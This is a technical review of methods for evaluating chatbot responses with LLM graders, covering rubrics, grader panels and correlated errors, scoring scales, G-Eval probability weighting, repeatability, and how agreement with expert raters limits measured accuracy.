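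Optimising the grader's prompt against real expert scores may work better. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used DSPy to add examples with human scores to the prompt. Average alignment with people rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. The result is encouraging, but it is based on only 20 samples for optimisation and 10 for the test.

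Agreement between models is a poor substitute for human scores when revising a rubric. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model that saw no human labels rewrote the clauses on which a panel of grader models disagreed most. The graders then agreed more with each other but no more with people, which can happen when a clearer rubric leads every grader to the same wrong interpretation.

### When splitting the criteria helps

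Splitting a rubric is meant to make each decision easier. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, argues that a single overall score requires a strong grader that can combine many considerations reliably, and that such a score hides the reasons for the result. RAND's results with small models on the biology questions fit the first of these claims.

Whether it helps to split a rubric into prompts for separate criteria depends on how complicated the rubric is. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared such prompts with full rubrics for grading student essays. For one essay task with a very complicated rubric, scores from nearly all the separate prompts correlated better with human scores than those from the full rubric (up to 0.464, against 0.437). For two tasks with simpler rubrics, scores from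 the full rubric correlated better than those from most of the separate prompts.

Once a developer has split the rubric into separate criteria, explaining each one at length may not help. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that detailed guidelines improved agreement when the grader gave one overall score, but a short prompt of keywords usually did better when the grader scored several traits.

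Automatically generated checklists have a mixed record too. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways and tested them with eight graders. Using a checklist only on responses where the grader's repeated scores varied produced significant differences in 20 of 48 tests when graders compared two responses, but in none of the 48 when they scored one. No way of writing the checklist was consistently best. The experts' scores correlated with each other at only 0.353 on the easier tasks, so a real improvement might have been hard to detect.

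Splitting the criteria also creates the problem of how to combine the answers. *AutoChecklist* (2026) converts the share of passed items to a 1-to-5 scale by multiplying it by 4 and adding 1, so seven passes out of ten give 3.8. In a test on 100 news summaries, one checklist's scores for factual consistency correlated at 0.835 with expert scores. On relevance, the more accurate of two checklists still differed from the experts by 0.719 points on average.

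A more basic weakness of a weighted sum is that high scores on some criteria can offset a serious failure on another. Suppose safety counts for 50% of the score, accuracy for 30% and completeness for 20%. An answer that dangerously tells the patient to take two tablets might get 1 for safety, 3 for accuracy and 5 for completeness. The total is 0.5 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.4, although the original rubric would give the answer a 1 for being dangerous. A failure on one criterion can decide the total only if the other criteria have almost no weight.

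*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) deals with this by turning the rubric into a fixed procedure before the grader sees any response, so that the result on one criterion can determine how the others count. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, its scores exactly matched human scores more often than those from direct scoring or a weighted sum on all four datasets of single responses. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes another approach, LLM-Rubric, in which a small network learns how individual human raters combine separate qualities into an overall judgment.

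Scoring each criterion separately can show where a grader fails, even when it doesn't improve the total score. Rao and Callison-Burch found that a grader caught 70% of the cases of excessive brevity in one dataset but only 14% of the cases of excessive length, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden. They also used the results on separate criteria as feedback for an AI agent that reviews papers, and the agent's score rose from 0.47 to 0.85.

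### How much the rubric can do for a cheap model

If a rubric contains all the necessary judgment, a cheap model should apply it as well as an expensive one. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before it replies), and then graded all the answers. Lin's rubrics include the official answer where the examiners published one, so most of this grading was reference-based.

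With these rubrics, the choice of grader hardly affected the scores. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between graders only 0.2%. More reasoning by Luna raised its answers' scores by up to 0.143 of full marks, but more reasoning by a grader changed the scores it gave by at most 0.006. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as the cheap graders.

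Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and measured the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when the variation in scores comes from the answers and close to 0 when it comes from the graders. The correlation was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with the official answer alone, and 0.628 with neither the criteria nor the official answer. Removing both also raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. Reasoning effort began to matter, because the graders now had to work out the answers themselves. They could do this on a mathematics question, where they still told good answers from bad ones. On questions that depended on the official answer, the gap in scores between the best and worst answers shrank to about a third.

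The title is therefore misleading for anyone building a reference-free grader. The experiment shows that an official answer can make up for a weaker grader, but it doesn't test the criteria without the answer, which is the usual reference-free arrangement. Yamauchi and colleagues tested that arrangement and found that criteria alone recovered most of the correlation with human scores for both models. Lin also had no human graders, so the results show that the models agreed with one another and could recognise the official answer, but not whether a Taiwanese examiner would have given the same marks.

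In the older study by Murugadoss and colleagues, GPT-4's scores for logical correctness, given without a reference answer, correlated at 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B and 0.33 for Phi-3. Only GPT-4 gave low scores to wrong solutions, while the other models mostly rated them highly. A stronger model is worth paying for when the grader has to work out the correct answer itself, but matters less when the prompt supplies it.

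No single model grades best on every benchmark. In RAND's tests, GPT-4o had the lowest error on essays and GPT-4.1 had the lowest on the other three benchmarks. A study of 21 models also found that the ranking of graders changed between benchmarks. RAND tested models that are now old, and left out reasoning models because they cost more and their scores are harder to reproduce. In Lin's experiment, more reasoning reduced the standard deviation of Luna's repeated scores from 0.080 to 0.038 of full marks.

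### Models trained to grade

Developers can also fine-tune a model for grading by training it further on examples of graded responses. Prometheus is the best-known example for single responses. It can run on a developer's own hardware, but it performed badly in both studies in this report that tested it. On harmful requests, RAND measured an error of 0.346 for Prometheus 1 and 0.098 for GPT-4.1, even though Prometheus 1's prompt format calls for a reference answer as well as a rubric. Murugadoss and colleagues found that Prometheus 2 reached a correlation of 0.266 with a full rubric, lower than all the general models they compared.

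RAND attributes this to Prometheus's older and weaker base model, so it isn't strong evidence against fine-tuning in general. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports a newer comparison, on benchmarks where the grader chooses between responses. Specialised graders didn't consistently beat general models there either, and even those with 70 billion parameters did poorly on some benchmarks.

Fine-tuning seems to make small models more consistent graders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reported an inconsistency score of 0.245 for a 3-billion-parameter version of Prometheus, compared with 0.530 for a general model of the same size. Greater consistency makes a grader easier to use, though its grades can still be wrong.

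*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that every fine-tuned grader it tested did worse to some degree on questions that weren't in the grader's training data. This is a particular problem for monitoring a chatbot, because users keep asking new questions.

One reason may be that examples of single responses don't show clearly why a response passed or failed, because answers to different questions differ in many ways besides the one that decided the label. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) therefore adds a second response to the same question that differs in whether it meets the criterion. The model learns from the contrast but still grades one response at a time afterwards.

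### Panels of graders

A developer can also have several models grade each item and take the average or the majority verdict, in the hope that the models' mistakes, including any tendency to favour their own writing, will cancel out. The 2024 paper that proposed PoLL found that a varied panel of small models could do better than a single large one.

This works only to the extent that the graders make different mistakes. A formula from survey statistics shows how much a panel is worth:

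n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of graders, ρ is the average correlation between their errors, and n_eff is the number of independent graders that would provide as much information. Nine graders count as nine if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and as one if they all make the same errors (ρ = 1).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent graders. However many similar models a developer added, the panel would never be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas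 nine independent graders would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. Methods that give better graders more weight recovered little of the lost accuracy. A panel can still be useful when a developer has no expert scores to show which model is best, since it protects against picking a bad one.

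Graders' errors overlap more when the graders are the strongest models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent graders. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Adding weaker open models to a panel of frontier models made the errors more varied. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent graders, but its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

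Ignoring the overlap can also lead to false conclusions about the systems under test. Ten graders who each judge the same 100 items provide less evidence than 1,000 independent judgments would. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 items from one dataset and tested each sample twice, first counting every vote separately and then counting each item once. In 28% of the samples, the difference was statistically significant only when every vote counted separately.

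*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving less weight to graders whose comparisons contradict one another, which requires no human labels. This weighting beat simple averaging on several text-quality datasets. It can identify a noisy grader, but not a mistake that all the graders make consistently.

These three studies used votes or comparisons, so their figures may not carry over to scores. The formula does apply to the random error in an average score, but not to leniency, because if every grader scores one point too high, the average will also be one point too high. Lin's exam study used scores and found almost no benefit from a larger panel. Reliability was 0.923 with two graders and 0.922 with six. Even the worst pair reached 0.869, so Lin recommends a second grader only as an inexpensive precaution.

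*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) compared models with human raters on students' answers in economics and medical education. On 91 of 103 criteria, replacing one human rater with a model didn't lower the group's agreement. The best setup varied with the task and the criterion, so the researchers advise checking each setup against human ratings before using it.

The same human ratings can show whether another grader is worth its cost. If the available models' errors have a correlation of 0.56, as in the frontier panel, two graders are worth 1.28 independent graders and three are worth 1.42.

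## Turning the grader's output into a score

When the grader replies "4" to the advice about the missed tablet, the simplest score to record is 4. This ignores how close the model came to writing a 3, and the same prompt might produce a 5 the next time. A developer can address both problems, but has to choose a scale first.

### Which scale to use

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each rated the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, with 25 from each. All raters could use fractions, such as 3.5 out of 5, so the scales differed only in their range.

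The researchers then compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average. They used an intraclass correlation that measures absolute agreement, so it falls if one group scores consistently higher than the other, even when both rank the items the same way.

| What the raters scored | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
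| Toxicity of statements (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Answers to open questions (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Agreement was highest on the 0-to-5 scale and lowest on the 0-to-10 scale, but I wouldn't make too much of this ranking, because 0-to-5 beat 0-to-100 by only 0.013 and each benchmark had only 25 items. The best scale also varied by benchmark. It was 0-to-10 on MT-Bench, the benchmark most like grading a chatbot, and 0-to-100 on STS-B. The model mattered more than the scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, agreement with the students was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral 7B, though Mistral reached 0.643 on the 0-to-100 scale.

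The overall figures also overstate how well the models graded written answers, because most of the agreement comes from sentence similarity, toxicity and moral choices. The average error doesn't show this difference. As a share of the scale, it was 0.100 for summaries and 0.102 for sentence similarity, but the correlation was 0.582 for summaries and 0.905 for sentence similarity. An error of that size matters more when the items' true scores are close together.

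A developer also cannot convert old scores to a new scale by multiplying them. Li and colleagues had each model rate all 5,497 benchmark items and rescaled the results to a common range. Mistral's scores for the same MT-Bench answers on the three scales had an agreement of only 0.479.

A wider scale doesn't necessarily give finer scores either. GPT-5 used only about 20 values between 0 and 100 in Landesberg's experiment. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared scales with 9 and 99 points. GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs on the 9-point scale and 20% on the 99-point scale. A scale with about five levels is a sensible default, partly because a person can describe every level in words.

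### G-Eval and the probability-weighted score

Finer scores can come from the model's probabilities instead. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, made this approach popular. Their method grades one quality at a time, such as the coherence of a summary:

1. The developer writes a short description of the task and defines the quality, with a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The developer adds the words "Evaluation Steps:" and the model writes its own instructions. For coherence, these were to find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score.
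3. The prompt now contains the description, the definition, these steps, the article and the summary. It ends with a form that has one blank, after the word "Coherence:".
4. The model fills in the blank, and a program reads the probability of each possible score.

The last step deals with two problems that Liu and colleagues noticed. Models often gave most responses the same digit, such as 3, and they usually wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Many responses therefore tied. G-Eval averages the possible scores instead, weighting each score s by its probability p(s):

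score = Σ s × p(s)

Suppose the grader reads two answers to the question about the tablet. For the first, it gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to the scores 3, 4 and 5, so the weighted score is 0.6 + 2.8 + 0.5 = 3.9. For the second, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.7 and 0.25, so the weighted score is 0.15 + 2.8 + 1.25 = 4.2. The most likely score is 4 in both cases, so a developer who recorded only the most likely score would see a tie. *TrustJudge* points out that very different sets of probabilities can share a most likely score, and that recording only this score discards the difference.

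Unlike GPTScore, G-Eval uses the probability of each score, not the probability of the response.

With GPT-4, G-Eval's scores for the SummEval news summaries had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings. UniEval, the best earlier method in the comparison, reached 0.474. (The four separate correlations that Liu and colleagues list for GPT-4 actually average 0.536, so their reported average doesn't quite match their own table.)

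### What researchers have learned since

The 0.514 correlation was due more to GPT-4 than to the weighting. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 still reached 0.502 without the weighting and 0.500 without the generated steps. The weighting helped the older GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

The figure is no longer unusual, but other models don't reliably reproduce it. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small open models as graders, Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged a correlation of 0.52 across the same four qualities. The comparison is rough because such figures depend on how researchers pool the summaries, which a later section explains. *AllSummedUp* (2025) reran G-Eval with two other open models, and one correlation for fluency was 0.45 below the published figure.

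There is better evidence for the weighted average itself. Wang, Zhang and Choi checked how often four graders gave the better of two responses the higher score, counting a tie as half right. Across scoring and comparison formats, the weighted average beat the most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases. When graders scored responses singly without first writing an explanation, it raised accuracy on the RewardBench dataset from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Licht and colleagues also used the weighted average when they found that scoring texts singly could match or beat comparing them. These experiments tested how graders ranked responses, so they don't show that a 3.9 is closer than a 4 to the score an expert would give.

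Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried subtracting a penalty for the chance of a low score. The penalty is the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean. In the tablet example, it is 0.40 for the first answer and 0.32 for the second, which lowers their scores to 3.50 and 3.88 and slightly widens the gap. The penalty raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench by only 0.4 points, but it suits medical advice, where a 20% chance of a 3 may matter more than a 10% chance of a 5.

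### Checking what the probabilities refer to

A program can calculate a weighted score even when the model's next token is unlikely to be a score. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran G-Eval's prompts on seven open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In 44,800 readings, the most probable next token was never one of the five scores. The prompt ends with a colon and no space after it, and the models tended to write the space first. When Qwen3-4B graded one of the qualities, the five digits together typically had a probability of about 1 in 80,000.

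This is easy to miss because programs usually divide the five probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1, which makes the resulting scores look normal. In this test, the scores' correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.06 to 0.63, depending on the model and the quality being graded. Guo and colleagues then supplied the missing space in the prompt and scored each full option. This technically correct method improved the correlation in 19 of 28 combinations of model and quality and lowered it in the other nine.

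Before using such scores, a developer should add up the probabilities of the permitted scores. Guo and colleagues treat a typical total below one half as a warning. It also helps to let the model write freely on a few items and read the output.

Reading the written reply instead of the probabilities can go wrong in a similar way. In one grading setup from the OpenCompass evaluation toolkit, the grader answers "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, but it is marking multiple-choice questions with their own options A to D. Guo and colleagues tested this setup with Llama 3 8B, which was also given the right option. The grader gave the wrong verdict on 44 of 500 items when the right option had the same letter as that verdict, and on one when the right option was moved to C or D.

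### When the interface hides the probabilities

Many commercial models don't provide their token probabilities. GPT-4 didn't when Liu and colleagues built G-Eval, so they asked for each score 20 times and used the frequencies to estimate the probabilities. Weighting each score by its frequency gives the average of the 20 scores. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, must be above 0 for this method, because at 0 the model always picks the most probable token. At 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

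Sampling is still useful for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support token probabilities, though another found that GPT-5.1 returned some. According to *GPT-5 models*, another discussion there, GPT-5 rejected every temperature except 1, which is the right setting for sampling.

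How many samples are enough depends on the difference the developer wants to detect. In the tablet example, single scores for the two answers have standard deviations of 0.54 and 0.51. If the developer averages k scores for each answer, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.54²/k + 0.51²/k)

With five samples per answer this is 0.33, which is larger than the true difference of 0.3. With 20 samples it is 0.17, so the averages will usually, but not always, be in the right order. A study of research quality, described in a later section, averages 30 runs.

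### Will the grader give the same score again?

Repeatability is how often a grader gives the same item the same score. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded each response three times at temperature 0 and gave 94% of them the same score every time, so scores can vary even at that setting. Raising the temperature to 0.3 barely changed the ranking of the responses.

Other graders have been much less consistent. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Over three runs on MT-Bench, alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three models tested. Even Qwen 3 gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases. On SummEval, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were consistent when grading coherence but not when grading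 fluency.

Inconsistent scores matter less when a developer only needs an average. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual lists, a grader scored 9,045 answers from each of three models, repeating each answer five times at temperature 0.7. Between 10% and 14% of the answers got a different score at least once, yet each model's average moved by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. That grader had reference lists, which probably made it more consistent. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini to grade 200 items per task ten times. The random variation was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

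Temperature mostly affects how much repeated scores vary and has little effect on their average. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of 12 essay graders, using a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores, but moved the average score by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. Temperature also had little effect on which scale had the highest agreement. Li and colleagues reran two models at four temperatures, and the 0-to-5 scale came first or tied for first in six of the eight tests.

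Rewording the prompt can do more damage. In the essay audit, the graders kept nearly the same order from strictest to most lenient when the Portuguese rubric was paraphrased (a rank correlation of 0.89). When the English rubric was paraphrased, the correlation was only 0.56, so a developer who picked the most lenient grader under one wording might have picked a different one under the other.

The shifts the audit found between model versions didn't go in a predictable direction, even within one family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Keeping the old version isn't always possible. The provider restricted access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so the English essays were scored without it.

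### What averaging can and can't fix

If a grader's single scores have a random variance of σ², the average of k repeated scores has a variance of σ²/k. As with a panel of graders, averaging does not remove errors that recur every time, such as leniency.

The essay audit measured each of these parts. The random variance between repeated scores was 1,877. Differences in strictness between graders added 4,048, and disagreements that depended on the essay or its topic added 3,716. From these figures, a single score from a randomly chosen grader would typically differ from the average of all graders by √(1,877 + 4,048 + 3,716), or about 98 points. Averaging three scores from that grader reduces the difference to 92 points, and averaging more can't reduce it below 88.

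By the study's standard, nine of the 12 graders were consistent enough after one run, and the other three after two. But even after three runs, the best grader outperformed a second trained rater at matching the first rater's scores on only one of four sets of English essays. Repeating the question is an easy way to get a steadier score, but that steadiness isn't evidence that the score is right.

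### Separating consistency from agreement with people

A grader's correlation with expert scores can be low because the grader is erratic, or because it consistently judges something different from what the experts judge. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes with a method from exam design.

Item response theory uses exam marks to estimate students' abilities, which can't be observed directly, together with the properties of the questions. Choi and colleagues replaced ability with the quality of a response, and the exam questions with four versions of the same grading prompt. One was the original, and the others had typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. None of these changes should affect the score a good grader gives.

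In their model, the probability that a response of quality θ gets a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

β_k is the quality at which a response has an even chance of scoring k or more, and α is how sharply the probability rises around that point. Take α = 2, β_4 = 0.5 and β_5 = 1.5. A response with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4 and a 27% chance of scoring 5, so it has a 46% chance of scoring exactly 4. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β values, but a response has the same θ under all of them. The model can therefore attribute a change in scores either to the prompt or to the response.

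The researchers used two tests of consistency, neither of which needs human scores. The first, prompt consistency, measures how much estimated quality varies among responses with the same score, and how much that figure changes between the four prompts. They accepted a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of up to 0.10. The second test required a marginal reliability of at least 0.70. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that comes from real differences between responses rather than from uncertainty in the estimates.

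None of the seven models passed both tests on every quality. When they graded the factual consistency of news summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores hardly varied with the prompt changes (0.07), but their reliability was only 0.55. GPT-4o mini had a reliability of 0.88 but a prompt variation of 0.92. A developer might fix GPT-4o mini by improving the prompt, while Gemini's result suggests a problem with the model or the scale. In a test on dialogue, moving from a 3-point to a 5-point scale improved reliability. For naturalness, the range across models rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95. A 7-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

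Choi and colleagues compared the models with people only after these tests. GPT-4o graded the summaries' factual consistency steadily enough to pass both tests, but its estimates were further from the human ones on this quality than on any other.

But their main measure of agreement, the Wasserstein distance, has a serious weakness. It measures how far one set of values would have to move to have the same distribution as another, and it ignores which response got which value. A grader that ranked every response in the opposite order from the experts could therefore have a distance of zero. The distance is also a poor test of leniency. The model assumes that quality averages about zero, so if a grader scores everything too high, the β values can absorb most of the difference. The consistency tests are more useful, but a developer still has to compare the scores item by item. When the researchers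 did this for text, the correlations were moderate, about 0.2 to 0.5.

### Should the grader reason before it scores?

Many prompts require the grader to give an explanation before the score. Yamauchi and colleagues found that explaining first made almost no difference when GPT-4o had detailed criteria. In G-Eval, the model writes evaluation steps once for each quality, before it receives any response, so those steps don't explain individual scores.

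Asking the model to explain before it scores often makes probability-weighted scores less accurate. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, weighted scores were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. For Llama 3.1 8B scoring single responses on RewardBench, accuracy was 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without. The reason seems to be that explaining first concentrates the model's probability on fewer scores. After an explanation, the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities was less than half as wide as without one, so taking the weighted average added little. When the researchers recorded only GPT-4o's most likely score, explaining first raised accuracy slightly, from 84.0% to 85.1%.

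Models trained to reason at length have had mixed results as graders. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models with similar models without reasoning, using G-Eval's prompts. It reports Kendall's tau, which, like Spearman's correlation, measures how well two sets of scores agree on order. On SummEval, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.351, while DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason first, averaged 0.399. R1 was much better on factual consistency (0.565 versus 0.331) but worse on the other three qualities.

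OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o mini on factual consistency and better on coherence and fluency. This is nearly the opposite of what one might expect, which is that reasoning would help with checking facts and get in the way of judging style. Giving o3-mini more reasoning effort changed its average by less than 0.005.

Reasoning seems to help more when the grader chooses between responses. On M-RewardBench, a multilingual test of this kind, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports scores of 84.45 for a reasoning model and 75.57 without reasoning. Lin's exam experiment suggests that reasoning matters most when the grader has to work out the correct answer itself.

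Explaining before scoring can make a grader less sensitive to prompt wording, but not every model benefits. In Choi and colleagues' dialogue test, GPT-4o's prompt variation for naturalness fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with more detailed instructions, and to 0.01 when it also explained first. With the same changes, GPT-4o mini's variation rose from 0.11 to 0.21 and then to 0.47.

If a developer can read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible score, it is usually better to ask for the score first and the explanation second, so that the explanation can't affect the score. If the interface hides those probabilities, or the grader has to check a calculation or a dose, it makes more sense to let the model reason before it gives a score, and to average the scores from several runs.

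## Collecting the expert scores the grader is compared with

To check whether a grader's scores are right, a developer needs a comparison set, which is a sample of responses that experts have also scored. A badly chosen set can make the grader look better or worse than it is.

### Choosing the responses

The answers should cover the whole range of quality, because the correlation between the grader's and the expert's scores depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Suppose the true quality of a chatbot's answers has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the grader and the expert each add random errors with a standard deviation of 0.7. Their scores will correlate at 1 / (1 + 0.49) = 0.67. If the developer tests only fairly good answers, whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.49) = 0.34, although the grader and the expert are as accurate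 as before.

This probably contributed to a result in *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), which used questions from Japan's national school assessment. GPT-4o and two people marked several models' answers, and for the subject of Japanese the two sets of marks had a correlation of about zero. There were only four open-ended questions, and nearly all the models got about 25% right by the human marks, so there was little difference between models for the grader to detect.

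A random sample of answers from a chatbot that usually works well has the same problem, because few of them are bad. The expert scores aren't known in advance, but the grader's own scores can be used to select a wider range of answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) drew 300 items from the bottom, middle and top thirds of its graders' scores, and warns that this wider range improves the agreement figures. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, also balanced its sample across score bands, but describes this as a more stringent test than the usual mix of mostly high scores. That is true for exact agreement, since a grader that gave everything top marks would often be right on the usual mix, but high correlation is normally easier to get on a balanced sample. A developer can account for these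 effects by reporting results both for the balanced sample and with the items weighted to match real use.

The set also needs hard cases. If only answers scoring 4 or higher will reach patients, the set should include many answers that could be a 3 or a 4, and some that sound authoritative but give the wrong advice.

### Choosing and instructing the experts

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human judgments from 20 datasets. On graded scales, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. The researchers suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria. Differences between the datasets could also explain the gap. Either way, agreement with non-experts is weak evidence that a grader would agree with experts.

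People without specialist training can sometimes rate answers if they have the correct answer in front of them. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, two of its authors rated answers independently and reached a kappa of 0.88 (agreement corrected for chance). They didn't need legal expertise because they had the official answer and the relevant legal documents. Developers often choose a reference-free grader because no official answer exists, and then the raters have to know the subject.

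The experts and the grader should also use the same rubric. Otherwise a developer can't tell whether they disagree about the response or were following different instructions. In *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?*, Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025) scored 96 random items themselves, using their grader's prompt and scale. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 to 0.90 between the three researchers and 0.77 to 0.82 between the grader and each of them. The prompt included an ideal answer, so these figures don't show how well a reference-free grader would do.

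Bavaresco and colleagues instead gave the models the instructions originally written for people. When a model refused to score an item, they substituted a random judgment, which lowers the model's agreement but stops it from benefiting by skipping difficult items.

Each expert should score alone, without seeing the grader's score or another expert's. If two pharmacists discuss an answer before scoring it, they may make the same mistake, and their agreement will make them look more reliable than they are. They can meet afterwards to settle disagreements, as long as the developer keeps the original scores.

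Finally, the developer should set the test items aside before working on the prompt. Otherwise, as with *HelpBench*, the result partly reflects how well the prompt suits those items.

### Why disagreement between experts limits the grader

Even a perfect grader can't correlate perfectly with experts who disagree among themselves. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, works out the limit from a standard model in exam research. The score that expert j gives response i is

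X_ij = T_i + ε_ij

T_i is the true score, meaning the average that a very large group of such experts would give, and ε_ij is that expert's random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from T rather than from error. Averaging more experts cancels out some of the error, and the Spearman–Brown formula shows how much this helps. If a single expert's scores have a reliability of r, the average of k experts has a reliability of

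r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.37 and three experts, this is 3 × 0.37 / (1 + 2 × 0.37) = 0.64.

A perfect grader would give every response its true score, T. The correlation between T and the experts' average is the standard deviation of T divided by the standard deviation of that average. This ratio, the agreement ceiling, equals the square root of the reliability. For these three experts it is √0.64 = 0.80.

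If a real grader correlates at 0.60 with the average of the three experts, dividing by the ceiling gives 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, the expected correlation if the experts' average contained no random error. Statisticians call this a correction for attenuation. A fuller version also divides by the square root of the grader's reliability, but the result then describes a grader with no random error, not the one the developer has.

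The table shows how the number of experts affects the ceiling when r = 0.37. The last column gives √(r × r_k), the expected correlation between the experts' average score and the scores of one more expert of the same quality.

| Experts averaged | Reliability of the average | Agreement ceiling | One more expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
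| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The first few extra experts help the most, and many tasks need them because single ratings are often unreliable. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), individual ratings had a reliability of only 0.49 to 0.55. By the same formula, three such raters together would reach 0.74 to 0.78.

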